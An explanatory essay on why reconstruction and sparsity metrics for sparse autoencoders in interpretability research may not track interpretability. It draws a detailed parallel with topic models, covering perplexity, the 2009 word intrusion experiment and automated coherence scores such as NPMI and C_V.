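# Why reconstruction metrics may mislead in judging interpretability dictionaries

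## Dictionaries, topic models and the scores used to judge them

Interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. One of its main methods breaks the network's internal states into a large dictionary of simpler parts that people can hopefully understand one at a time. Researchers mostly learn these dictionaries with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network, and mostly judge an SAE by how accurately it reconstructs the states. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the network uses those parts, or that people can understand them. Researchers who study collections of text had already run into much the same problem with topic models, which have their own measure of fit.

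### Activations and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In a layer of 512 neurons, the activation has 512 entries, one per neuron, which also define a point in a 512-dimensional space.

Activations are often hard to interpret one neuron at a time, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

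The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. On this hypothesis, a network represents each feature (a property of the input, such as being in Arabic script) as a direction in the space of activations, and it stores more features than the space has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Because the directions overlap slightly, when one feature is present, others look slightly present too. This interference does little harm if each feature is rare, since two features then seldom occur together.

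Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It stored more features than it had dimensions when the features were mostly absent. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks.

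Researchers still disagree about how far superposition makes individual neurons hard to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons, which came from an early image model with design flaws that later models mostly lack. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a language model's output, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged, and found that the largest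 model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, although they make up a smaller share of its neurons.

If single neurons turn out to be readable, there is less reason to learn a dictionary. But few of today's interpretability tools use neurons, as Shone and Dunlap themselves note, and any learned dictionary still needs to be tested.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

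Suppose the superposition hypothesis is right. Then an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, with most of the weights at zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues write the decomposition in this form:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the activation, b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction of length one, and each f is how strongly that direction is present. The number of directions, m, is larger than the number of dimensions of x, often many times larger. Much of the literature calls the learned entries "features", but "latents" is safer because it reserves "feature" for what the network itself represents, which a latent may or may not capture.

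An SAE computes the strengths and the reconstruction in two steps. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset to each result and replaces every negative number with zero (an operation that engineers call ReLU):

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds everything up to give the reconstruction, x̂:

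x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of the decoder matrix W_dec are the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets, over a very large sample of activations, to make this quantity small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The left-hand term is the squared error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the latents. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse, and lowering it does the reverse. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that with no penalty, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could reconstruct its input without separating anything.

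A made-up example in two dimensions shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and there are three latents: A with direction (1, 0), B with direction (0, 1) and C with direction (0.6, 0.8). Firing A at strength 3 and B at strength 4 rebuilds the activation exactly, and so does firing C alone at strength 5. The squared error is zero either way, but the strengths add up to 7 with A and B and only 5 with C, so the objective favours C. C is the right choice if the network has one feature in that direction and the wrong one if two separate features happened to occur together, but the objective is the same in both cases.

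Later designs produce sparsity in other ways. Because the penalty acts on strength, it also shrinks the latents that should be active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by dropping the penalty and using TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalizes the number of active latents directly. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU for a set of SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

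The dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on activations from a layer of 512 neurons. A year later, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

All these objectives leave out what the latents mean to a person and what the rest of the network does with the activation. Because training does not use a latent's effect on the network's output, Bricken and colleagues were able to examine that effect afterwards as a separate check.

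### Explained variance, L0 and loss recovered

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. To compute it, one divides the average squared error by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, and subtracts the result from one:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 and the SAE's average squared error is 15. The unexplained share is 15/100, so the explained variance is 0.85. A useless SAE that gave the mean activation every time would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Some papers report the unexplained share instead, which is the same information turned round.

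Explained variance pools all directions, so those with the most variance dominate it. In many language models, a few activation values are enormous, and most of the variance then lies along a single direction. Suppose this direction holds 99 of the 100 units of variance, and an SAE reconstructs it perfectly but misses a third of the remaining unit. Its explained variance is 0.997. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more extreme case in Qwen-2.5-7B, where their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The gap varies between models. In Gemma Scope 2, a published set of SAEs, excluding the dominant direction roughly doubles the unexplained share, and in some other published dictionaries, rescaling the activations has already removed much of the problem.

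L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents active on one input, so an SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80 describes a typical token with 80 of them. A lower L0 means a person has fewer latents to look at. In *SAEBench*, a large benchmark for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing methods across L0 values from 20 to 200, because many other scores change with sparsity.

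Explained variance treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not they matter to the network. Loss recovered is meant to correct for that. A language model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, and lower is better. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) spells out the usual procedure, which takes three runs of the model on the same text. One run leaves the model alone. In another, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at the chosen layer, and the later layers have to work with that. In the remaining run a list of zeros replaces the activation, as a stand-in for having no information at all. Then:

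loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the score so that an SAE that always outputs zeros gets 0% and one that reconstructs its input perfectly gets 100%.

Suppose the loss is 2.0 originally, 12 with the activation removed and 2.2 with the reconstruction. The score is (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2.0), or 98%, even though the reconstruction raises the network's loss by a tenth. The score is high because removing the activation does so much damage that almost any reconstruction is a large improvement by comparison.

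Something similar happened when Gao and colleagues put their largest SAE into GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by this formula, but the resulting loss matched that of a language model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power, which most people would call a much weaker model. For this reason, they prefer to report the equivalent computing power.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a milder baseline, replacing the activation with an average activation instead of zeros, on the grounds that zeros push the network into states it never normally enters and so exaggerate the damage. If the average brought the loss in the invented example to 4 instead of 12, the same SAE would score (4 − 2.2)/(4 − 2.0), or 90%. Percentages from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same baseline. The plain rise in loss, which He and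 colleagues report, avoids this problem.

Explained variance and the effect on loss don't always change together, either. In He and colleagues' Qwen3 SAEs, raising the L0 had little effect on explained variance but generally brought the network's loss closer to the original.

### The plot of error against sparsity

Neither reconstruction nor sparsity means much alone, since an SAE can improve either one by worsening the other. Papers that propose a new kind of SAE therefore usually plot them together, with L0 on the horizontal axis and reconstruction error (or the loss) on the vertical. Each trained SAE is a point, and training several with different values of λ or k gives a curve. A lower curve is better, because it means a smaller error with the same number of active latents. Gao and colleagues compared methods this way, with 32,768 latents each, and found that TopK did better than the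 standard ReLU design and about as well as the Gated SAE.

The comparison is less fair when the dictionaries differ in size, because a larger one has more entries to choose from and so reaches a low error more easily. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an imaginary SAE that has infinitely many latents and uses exactly one at a time. It could hold a separate latent for every possible activation, which would give it zero error and an L0 of one. This is the best possible position on the plot, but the SAE would be a lookup table with no structure.

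No real SAE comes close to that, so the curve may still be useful in practice, but the example shows that a better position on the plot doesn't by definition make a dictionary better. Karvonen and colleagues call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" and observe that it has dominated SAE development, with results on interpretability often inconclusive or secondary.

### Topic models and perplexity

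A topic model does for a collection of documents roughly what an SAE does for a collection of activations. The best-known kind is latent Dirichlet allocation, introduced by Blei, Ng and Jordan in their 2003 paper of that name. It assumes a simplified process for generating documents, in which word order plays no part. A topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, so a topic about the arts gives a high probability to "film" and a low one to "tax". The process first draws a mixture of topics for the document, perhaps 70% arts and 30% budgets. For each word position, it then picks a topic at random according to the mixture and draws a word from that topic's distribution.

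The story is useful because a computer can run it backwards, though nobody believes that people write this way. Given only the documents and a chosen number of topics, the fitting procedure searches for the topics and mixtures that would make the observed words probable.

Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 news articles from the Associated Press and printed the most probable words of four of them. The names are their own:

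- Arts: film, music, movie, play, actor, opera
- Budgets: million, tax, budget, billion, federal, spending
- Children: children, women, child, families, parents, welfare
- Education: school, students, teachers, Manigat, Namphy, Haiti

Most users of a topic model mainly look at these lists. The last list includes Manigat and Namphy, Haitian leaders of the 1980s, and a reader immediately notices that their names look out of place in a topic about schools. The model seems to have mixed in some news from Haiti.

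The standard measure of fit would not expose it. Perplexity is a measure of how poorly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. One holds back some documents (Blei and colleagues held back a tenth), asks what probability the fitted model gives to the words in them, and computes

perplexity = exp(−(sum of log p(document)) / (total number of words))

with both sums running over the held-back documents. This equals one divided by the typical probability per word, where "typical" means the geometric mean. A model that typically gives each word a probability of 1 in 2,000 has a perplexity of 2,000. Lower is better.

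Perplexity does detect real failures. Blei and colleagues compared latent Dirichlet allocation with a simpler model that allows each document only one topic. With five topics and no correction for overfitting, the simpler model's perplexity on the news articles was 220 million. A new document nearly always contains some word that its one topic has hardly ever produced, and a few such words are enough to make the perplexity very high. Even with a correction, the simpler model did worse than latent Dirichlet allocation, as did the other models they tried.

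So the score is good evidence that a model predicts new documents well. But it is one number for the whole model, and it doesn't measure whether the top words of any topic belong together. Blei and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they chose the word "topics" to appeal to intuition, and that they made "no epistemological claims" for them beyond their use in representing distributions over words. But *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reports that people mainly use topic models to find categories that a human can interpret, and that perplexity is a poor guide for this purpose because it diverged from human judgement when researchers compared the two.

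Topic models are similar to SAEs. A topic corresponds to a dictionary direction, a document to an activation, and the document's mixture of topics to the strengths of the latents. Researchers have also derived SAEs as a form of topic model. Both are trained without labels and have a measure of fit that is easy to compute, but that measure leaves out the reason people want the topics or directions.

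### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, a score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result. It is valid, in the definition Hoyle and colleagues use, to the extent that it captures the real-world quality people want it to capture. Shoe size is a reliable measurement of a schoolchild but not a valid test of reading. Across a whole school it rises with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but increasing a child's shoe size would not improve their reading.

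The validity of a score depends on its use. Explained variance is a valid measure of how much variance an SAE reproduces, and perplexity is a valid measure of prediction. Either can mislead when a researcher uses it as a proxy metric, a measurable score used in place of the quality the researcher cares about. For an SAE, that quality might be that its latents match the network's features, that a person can understand them, or that they help with a practical task. These may require different evidence.

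The match with the network's features is the hardest to check, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Karvonen and colleagues give this as the reason researchers train SAEs on sparsity and reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work but found none satisfactory. They tried the total information needed to describe both the SAE and the data, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed to them. They relied instead on several kinds of evidence, including reading examples by hand, reconstruction error, and toy models whose true features they knew. They also left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features, or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

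Reconstruction error also cannot always settle which of two dictionaries to believe. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same activations of GPT-2, a small language model, from different random starting points. Of the 50 latents whose removal most harmed the model's predictions, an average of 47 had no close match in another run. Delisle and Tan trace this to the dominant direction in the activations, which many different sets of latents can reconstruct equally well. At most one of those sets can match the way the network itself divides that direction, if it divides it at all, and reconstruction error cannot be used to identify which one.

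## People judging topics: the 2009 word intrusion experiment

In the 2000s, researchers who proposed a new topic model usually printed a few sensible-looking topics and then compared models by how well they predicted held-out documents. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues also had people judge the topics. The model that generally predicted best produced the topics that people had the most trouble with.

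### Three models and their predictive scores

The experiment compared three kinds of topic model, which differ mainly in how they represent the mixture of topics in a document. Latent Dirichlet allocation treats topics as nearly independent, so a document partly about genetics is hardly more likely than any other to be partly about medicine. The correlated topic model drops this assumption and learns which topics tend to occur together. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), the oldest of the three, makes no assumptions about the mixtures and fits a separate one for each document, so its number of parameters grows with the collection, which makes it prone to overfitting.

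Chang and colleagues fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics to 8,447 New York Times articles and, separately, to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, giving 18 fitted models. They first removed all proper nouns, because people in early trials had needed too much encyclopedic knowledge to do the tasks. This step would have deleted Manigat and Namphy, the names that looked out of place in Blei and colleagues' education topic.

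They held back a fifth of each collection and computed the average log probability that each model gave to a word in it. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, this was −7.4266 for latent Dirichlet allocation and −7.3872 for the correlated topic model. In terms of perplexity, that is about 1,680 against 1,615, so the correlated topic model did about 4% better. The same conversion for all 18 models gives these perplexities (lower is better):

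| Collection | Topics | Latent Dirichlet allocation | Correlated topic model | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 50 | 1,512 | 1,531 | 1,538 |
| New York Times | 100 | 1,445 | 1,429 | 1,456 |
| New York Times | 150 | 1,405 | 1,403 | 1,392 |
| Wikipedia | 50 | 1,855 | 1,869 | 1,878 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | 1,742 | 1,700 | 1,763 |
| Wikipedia | 150 | 1,680 | 1,615 | 1,695 |

The correlated topic model has the lowest perplexity in only three of the six rows, and some of the gaps are tiny. Its lead is clearer on another predictive measure, where it does best in five of the six rows. For each document, this measure is how high the words that occur in it come when the whole vocabulary is ranked by probability.

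### Finding the word that doesn't belong

Word intrusion, which researchers have since adapted to SAE latents, tests whether the top words of a topic belong together. Suppose a topic's five most probable words are "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". The experimenter adds an intruder, such as "apple", which has a low probability in this topic but a high one in some other topic. Its low probability here makes it unlikely to belong with the animals, and its high probability elsewhere keeps people from picking it out merely because it is rare. A worker then sees the six words in random order and clicks on the one that doesn't belong. Most people immediately pick "apple". If the six words are instead "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire", people can only guess, with a one in six chance of being right.

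The score for a topic is its model precision, the share of workers who find the intruder:

MPₖ = (1/S) × Σₛ 1(iₖₛ = ωₖ)

Here S is the number of workers, iₖₛ is the word that worker s chose for topic k, and ωₖ is the intruder. The expression 1(…) equals one if the worker chose the intruder and zero otherwise. If six of eight workers find the intruder, the model precision is 0.75.

Chang and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each job contained ten items and paid 7 to 15 cents, and eight different workers did each job. According to the team's conference slides, workers judged 50 topics from each fitted model, and the choice of intruder varied.

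One New York Times topic, with the words "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting", had high precision. Another had the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers clicked on "taxis". They had in effect found a mistake in the topic, but their answer counted as wrong because "taxis" was one of the model's top words for it, so the topic scored at most one in eight.

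Average precision mostly fell between about 0.65 and 0.8, far above the one in six expected from guessing. Latent Dirichlet allocation did best in most cases, and the correlated topic model did worst overall. On Wikipedia with 150 topics, the correlated topic model had its largest lead in perplexity, but people still spotted the intruding word more often in topics from latent Dirichlet allocation.

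### Finding the topic that doesn't belong

A topic model also assigns topics to documents, and those assignments can be wrong even if every topic makes sense. To test them, Chang and colleagues showed workers the title and first 500 characters of a document and four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three were the document's most probable topics according to the model. The fourth, the intruder, was chosen at random from the document's low-probability topics.

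An item might use the New York Times article "Forget the Bootleg, Just Download the Movie Legally", with three probable topics that begin "computer, technology, system", "play, film, movie" and "sell, sale, store", and an intruder that begins "fireplace, garage, house". A worker who thinks those three topics fit the article will click on the one about houses.

Some wrong answers are worse than others, so the score takes account of how strongly the model associates the chosen topic with the document:

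topic log odds = average over workers of log(θ_intruder / θ_chosen)

Each θ is the share of the document that the model assigns to a topic. In an example from Chang and colleagues, the intruder has a 5% share. A worker who finds it scores log(0.05/0.05), or 0, the best result. Clicking on a topic with a 15% share scores −1.1, and one with a 50% share scores −2.3.

Again, latent Dirichlet allocation and pLSI generally beat the correlated topic model. Scores also varied a lot between documents. People's judgments matched the model's topics well for the Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop", which is about one dance, and badly for "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

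This result is a little harder to interpret than the one for words, because the formula depends on how each model spreads its probabilities. If the intruder's share were 0.05% instead of 5%, the same click on the 15% topic would score −5.7 instead of −1.1. The settings that Chang and colleagues used for latent Dirichlet allocation and pLSI keep small shares away from zero. If the correlated topic model's small shares were closer to zero, some of its lower score may come from the formula, even if workers made no more mistakes with it than with the other models.

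### Finer topics

In every column of the table, perplexity falls as the number of topics rises, so someone choosing the number of topics by perplexity would pick 150 each time. The human scores did not support that choice. Chang and colleagues plotted model precision against predictive likelihood and found that the trend lines sloped downwards. They suggested that more fine-grained topics are less useful to people. The precision of pLSI in particular dropped with more topics, possibly because of overfitting. In the topic intrusion task, the scores for latent Dirichlet allocation and pLSI hardly changed with the number of topics, while those for the correlated topic model got worse as its predictions improved.

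This is weak evidence for a general trend, since each model has only three data points per collection. More topics could also make the test itself harder, because more of the possible intruders then come from closely related topics. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) ran word intrusion on six kinds of topic model fitted to philosophy of science articles. Most did better with about 10 topics than with about 50, including BERTopic, which dropped from 100% accuracy to 82%. But latent Dirichlet allocation did better with about 50, and Prouteau and colleagues concluded that they would need far more annotations to establish any trend.

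### Were some intruders harder to spot?

Chang and colleagues noted that the correlated topic model's low precision could reflect difficult items rather than bad topics. The model is designed to find topics that tend to occur together, so an intruder taken from another of its topics may be closely related to the words around it.

A coherent topic can score poorly on word intrusion when the intruder happens to fit with the topic's words. *Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) reports two examples from the 2009 data. In one, the intruder "singer" appeared among "composer", "jazz", "music", "opera" and "piano", and only 63% of answers were right. In the other, the intruder "village" appeared among "census", "ethnic", "female", "male" and "population", and only a quarter of answers were right.

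The effect seems to be small on average. Prouteau and colleagues measured how similar each intruder was in meaning to the topic's top words and found a correlation of −0.145 with accuracy, so similarity accounts for about 2% of the variation. Adjusting for it didn't change their ranking of the models. However, they didn't test the correlated topic model, where the problem is probably worst.

A second experiment by Lau and colleagues is more useful here because it used the 2009 topics themselves. They removed the intruders and asked new workers to rate, on a three-point scale, how well the remaining words belonged together. The average ratings for the nine fitted models per collection correlated with average model precision at 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.92 for the New York Times. If hard intruders had been the main reason for the correlated topic model's low scores, its topics should have done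 noticeably better without them, and the correlation would probably have been weaker. So the intruders are unlikely to explain most of the result.

For single topics, the two methods agreed much less, with correlations of about 0.65. One stray word can ruin a topic's precision, as "taxis" did, while a rater may overlook it. Conversely, everyone found the intruder (presumably "unionist") in the list "choice", "count", "give", "i.e.", "simply", "unionist", although raters thought the other words hardly belonged together. *In Search of Coherence and Consensus* (Morstatter and Liu, 2018) therefore treats model precision as covering only part of a topic's interpretability, and proposes also measuring how closely the top words relate to one another. Model precision looks like a reasonable way to compare whole models, but it's a poor basis for accepting or rejecting any one topic.

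### Eight workers, none of them specialists

Hoyle and colleagues used simulated answers to work out how many people such an experiment needs. They decided that it needs at least fifteen workers per topic to have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference between models, and they judged the eight used in 2009 to be too few.

If three quarters of all possible workers would find a given intruder, a sample of eight will typically miss that figure by about 15 percentage points. Averaging over 50 topics reduces the error to about 2 points, though differences between topics add to it. Small gaps between models in the 2009 results therefore mean little. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance, because it appeared in two collections and Lau and colleagues' new workers largely agreed with it.

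Hiring more workers would also not make them representative of the people who use topic models, who are mostly specialists studying a collection they know. Hoyle and colleagues found a New York Times topic containing "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "listed", "kitchen", "broker" and "weeks". Only 23% of their crowdworkers identified the intruder. The words come from the newspaper's real estate listings, and anyone who had worked with the collection would probably have recognized them. Workers did equally badly on a topic drawn from its obituaries.

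Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, object to both the word intrusion task and the people chosen to do it. Researchers who use topic models read a topic's words, and often its documents, and try to label it rather than look for intruders. So Doogan and Buntine had four subject-matter experts label topics from tweets about Australian politics, and recorded how many experts could label each topic and how closely their labels agreed.

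Both objections particularly weaken the 2009 finding about finer topics. A narrow topic is more likely to need specialist knowledge, so it could be useful to a historian even if a crowdworker can't make use of it.

### What the experiment supports

The experiment found cases where the model that predicted better had topics that people understood less well. A few such cases are enough to show that good fit doesn't guarantee interpretability, and none of the objections seems strong enough to explain them all away. Someone who knows only that two topic models have perplexities of 1,680 and 1,615 can't tell which will make more sense to a reader.

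Chang and colleagues found that predictive scores correlated negatively with human scores, but they tested three kinds of model at three sizes each and left the effect of fitting methods and settings to future work. That is too little evidence to conclude that better fit generally makes topics worse. One comparison in their results points the other way. Latent Dirichlet allocation had a lower perplexity than pLSI in five of the six rows, and in most cases people did better with its topics too. Overfitting can plausibly harm both prediction and interpretability, so a very bad perplexity may still be a useful warning.

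Chang and colleagues recommended that developers evaluate topic models on real tasks instead of optimizing likelihood. They also suggested building a computational substitute for the human judges, and other researchers soon developed automated coherence scores for that purpose.

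## Automated coherence scores: validation and dispute

Experiments with people take time and money, so a developer testing hundreds of settings can't run one for each. From 2010, researchers built coherence scores, which a computer calculates from counts of a topic's top words in a body of text. Early tests found close agreement with human ratings, and coherence scores largely replaced perplexity for comparing topic models. Later tests found much weaker agreement, and researchers still dispute how far to trust the scores.

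### Scoring a topic by counting words

Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, fitted topics to 55,000 news articles and 12,000 books. They then asked people to rate topics from one to three based on the ten most probable words. Everyone gave the highest score to a news topic beginning "space, earth, moon, science" and the lowest to another beginning "king, bond, berry, bill".

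The team looked for an automatic method that would reproduce these ratings. Methods that used WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings, did poorly, with correlations of at most 0.38 on the news topics. A much cruder method, counting how often each pair of top words occurred close together in Wikipedia, reached 0.78, about the same as agreement among the human raters (0.79).

The counts go into a formula called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

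PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

A window of ten words slides along the text. P(a) is the share of windows that contain word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. If the two words occurred independently, P(a, b) would equal P(a) times P(b) and their PMI would be zero. A topic's ten words form 45 pairs, and the topic's score is the mean or median of the pairs' PMI values.

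In *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011) proposed a score, now known as UMass, that uses only the documents the topic model was fitted to. For each pair of top words, it calculates what share of the documents containing the higher-ranked word also contain the lower-ranked one, then takes the logarithm. This score also correlated with human ratings, this time from experts.

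UMass does not correct for chance, so it can favour common words. If two unrelated words each occur in half of all documents, they will occur together in half of the documents that contain the higher-ranked word. A related but rarer pair gets a lower score if its words occur together in only a tenth of the documents that contain its higher-ranked word.

### Normalized pointwise mutual information

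PMI has the opposite bias. If two words always occur together, their PMI is −log P(a, b), which grows as the words get rarer. In base-10 logarithms, an inseparable pair that occurs in one window in 100 has a PMI of 2, and one that occurs in one window in 10,000 has a PMI of 4. Lau and colleagues improved Newman's score by dividing each PMI by its highest possible value for a pair that occurs together that often. The result is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

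NPMI(a, b) = PMI(a, b) / −log P(a, b)

NPMI is 1 for words that only occur together, 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and close to −1 for words that almost never occur together. A topic's NPMI is the average over its word pairs, though some papers use the sum.

Suppose two words each have a probability of 0.01 and occur together with a probability of 0.001. Chance would give 0.0001, so they occur together ten times as often as expected. The base-10 logarithm of 10 is 1 and −log 0.001 is 3, so the NPMI is 1/3, or about 0.33. If two rarer words each have a probability of 0.0001 and always occur together, they do so 10,000 times as often as expected, and their NPMI is 4/4, or 1.

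The normalization removes the extra reward for rarity itself, since two common words that always occurred together would also score 1. But common words almost never do. "Film" and "actor" are closely related, yet each appears in many passages without the other. Two jargon terms from the same kind of document may rarely occur apart. A topic made of jargon can therefore get a much higher NPMI than a topic made of everyday words that any reader would recognize as belonging together.

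### Strong correlations from nine models

NPMI became the standard score largely because of correlations that Lau and colleagues reported in 2014. They used the topics from the 2009 word intrusion experiment, with new human ratings, and averaged the ratings and the NPMI scores over all the topics of each fitted model. The two averages correlated at 0.90 for the Wikipedia topics and 0.98 for the New York Times topics when the word counts came from a larger sample of the same source. Plain PMI correlated with the ratings about as strongly for the New York Times topics, but at only 0.49 for the Wikipedia topics.

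Each of these correlations comes from only nine fitted models. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.90 over nine points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.59 to 0.98. That interval is too narrow, because the nine models are three kinds at three sizes each and so are not independent. One kind, the correlated topic model, had scored worst in the 2009 human evaluation, so an automated score that did little more than rank it last would correlate well with the human results.

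Lau and colleagues also trained a program to find the intruding word from co-occurrence counts. Across models, its success correlated with people's at 0.83 to 0.95 when the counts came from the matching source. The correlation was weaker across single topics, at about 0.55 to 0.65. The judgments of two groups of people on the same topics correlated at about 0.75, so the program was a reasonable substitute for human judges but noticeably worse.

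### The defect in C_V

Another popular score, C_V, comes from the makers of Palmetto, a free tool for calculating coherence. In their own 2015 evaluation, it matched human ratings better than any other score they tried. DICE Research describes the calculation on the tool's website. Each word gets a list of its NPMI values with all of the topic's top words, calculated using a window of 110 words, and these lists are added together. C_V is the average cosine similarity between each word's list and the sum. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. This indirect comparison is useful because two words that seldom appear together can still score well if they occur near the same other words.

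*Large-Scale Correlation Analysis of Automated Metrics for Topic Models* (Lim and Lauw, 2023) found that this method can give high scores to unrelated words. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so programs add a tiny constant, 10⁻¹², to the probability that two words occur together. Pairs of words that never occur together then all get similar negative values, so the words' lists of values are nearly the same and their cosine similarity is high.

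Under Lim and Lauw's formula, a meaningless topic can score higher than a modestly coherent one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a topic's ten words each occur in 1% of windows and no two occur together. Every pair gets an NPMI of −0.67, so each word's list contains nine values of −0.67 and one value of 1, for the word paired with itself. The topic's C_V is 0.71, while a topic in which every pair has an NPMI of 0.15 gets 0.68.

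Until September 2022, Palmetto also squared the NPMI values, which turned the negative ones positive. With squaring, the meaningless topic scores 0.95 and the modestly coherent one 0.38.

Lim and Lauw's correction is to leave out the constant and count undefined values as zero, which brings the meaningless topic down to 0.32 (without squaring). To see the effect at scale, they generated hundreds of thousands of ten-word lists, ranging from closely related words to random ones, and correlated C_V with three other scores. C_P is another score from the makers of Palmetto, which measures how far the presence of one word makes another more likely. All counts come from Wikipedia, and the correction applies to every score in the comparison:

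| C_V correlated with | Before, plain | Before, squared | After, plain | After, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPMI | 0.69 | −0.59 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| C_P | 0.64 | −0.63 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| UMass | 0.11 | −0.72 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

In the older, squared version of C_V, lists that scored better generally scored worse on every other measure. DICE Research now advises against using C_V because of known problems. Any published comparison that used it is hard to interpret unless the paper explains how the program handled words that never occur together. The corrected version seems safe, but it adds little to plain NPMI because the two have a correlation of 0.95.

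UMass still disagrees with the other scores. When Lim and Lauw kept only the lists with a positive NPMI, the correlation between UMass and NPMI fell from 0.58 to −0.09. The two scores seem unrelated among topics that are at all coherent by NPMI, so at most one of them can be a good measure of the coherence people see in those topics.

### A winner by NPMI but not by people

The early correlations came from classical topic models, such as latent Dirichlet allocation. Most newer models use neural networks, and many also use numerical representations of words learned from large amounts of text. Neural models often get a much higher NPMI than any model in the 2014 data. Hoyle and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that none of the forty papers they surveyed had systematically checked whether people also prefer the neural models' topics.

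They compared latent Dirichlet allocation with two neural models, the Dirichlet-VAE and the Embedded Topic Model. They tried 164 settings for each model and kept the version with the highest NPMI, as a developer would. They fitted fifty topics per model to Wikipedia articles and another fifty to New York Times articles. At least fifteen crowdworkers then judged each topic in a word intrusion task and a rating task with a three-point scale.

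The Dirichlet-VAE had by far the highest NPMI, and latent Dirichlet allocation was a clear second. On the Wikipedia articles, the average NPMI of a topic's top five words was 0.256 for the Dirichlet-VAE and 0.156 for latent Dirichlet allocation. Human evaluation did not confirm this lead. The Dirichlet-VAE did better on word intrusion, but latent Dirichlet allocation got better ratings, and the gaps were small. Average ratings were all between 2.5 and 2.8, and workers found 70% to 80% of the intruders.

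Across individual topics, NPMI's correlation with the human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task, the collection and the text that supplied the word counts. C_V did about as well, at 0.20 to 0.46. C_V's defect may have mattered little here, since reasonably good topics seldom consist of words that never occur together. Wikipedia counts generally worked best, even for the New York Times topics, whereas Lau and colleagues had obtained their best results with counts from the matching source.

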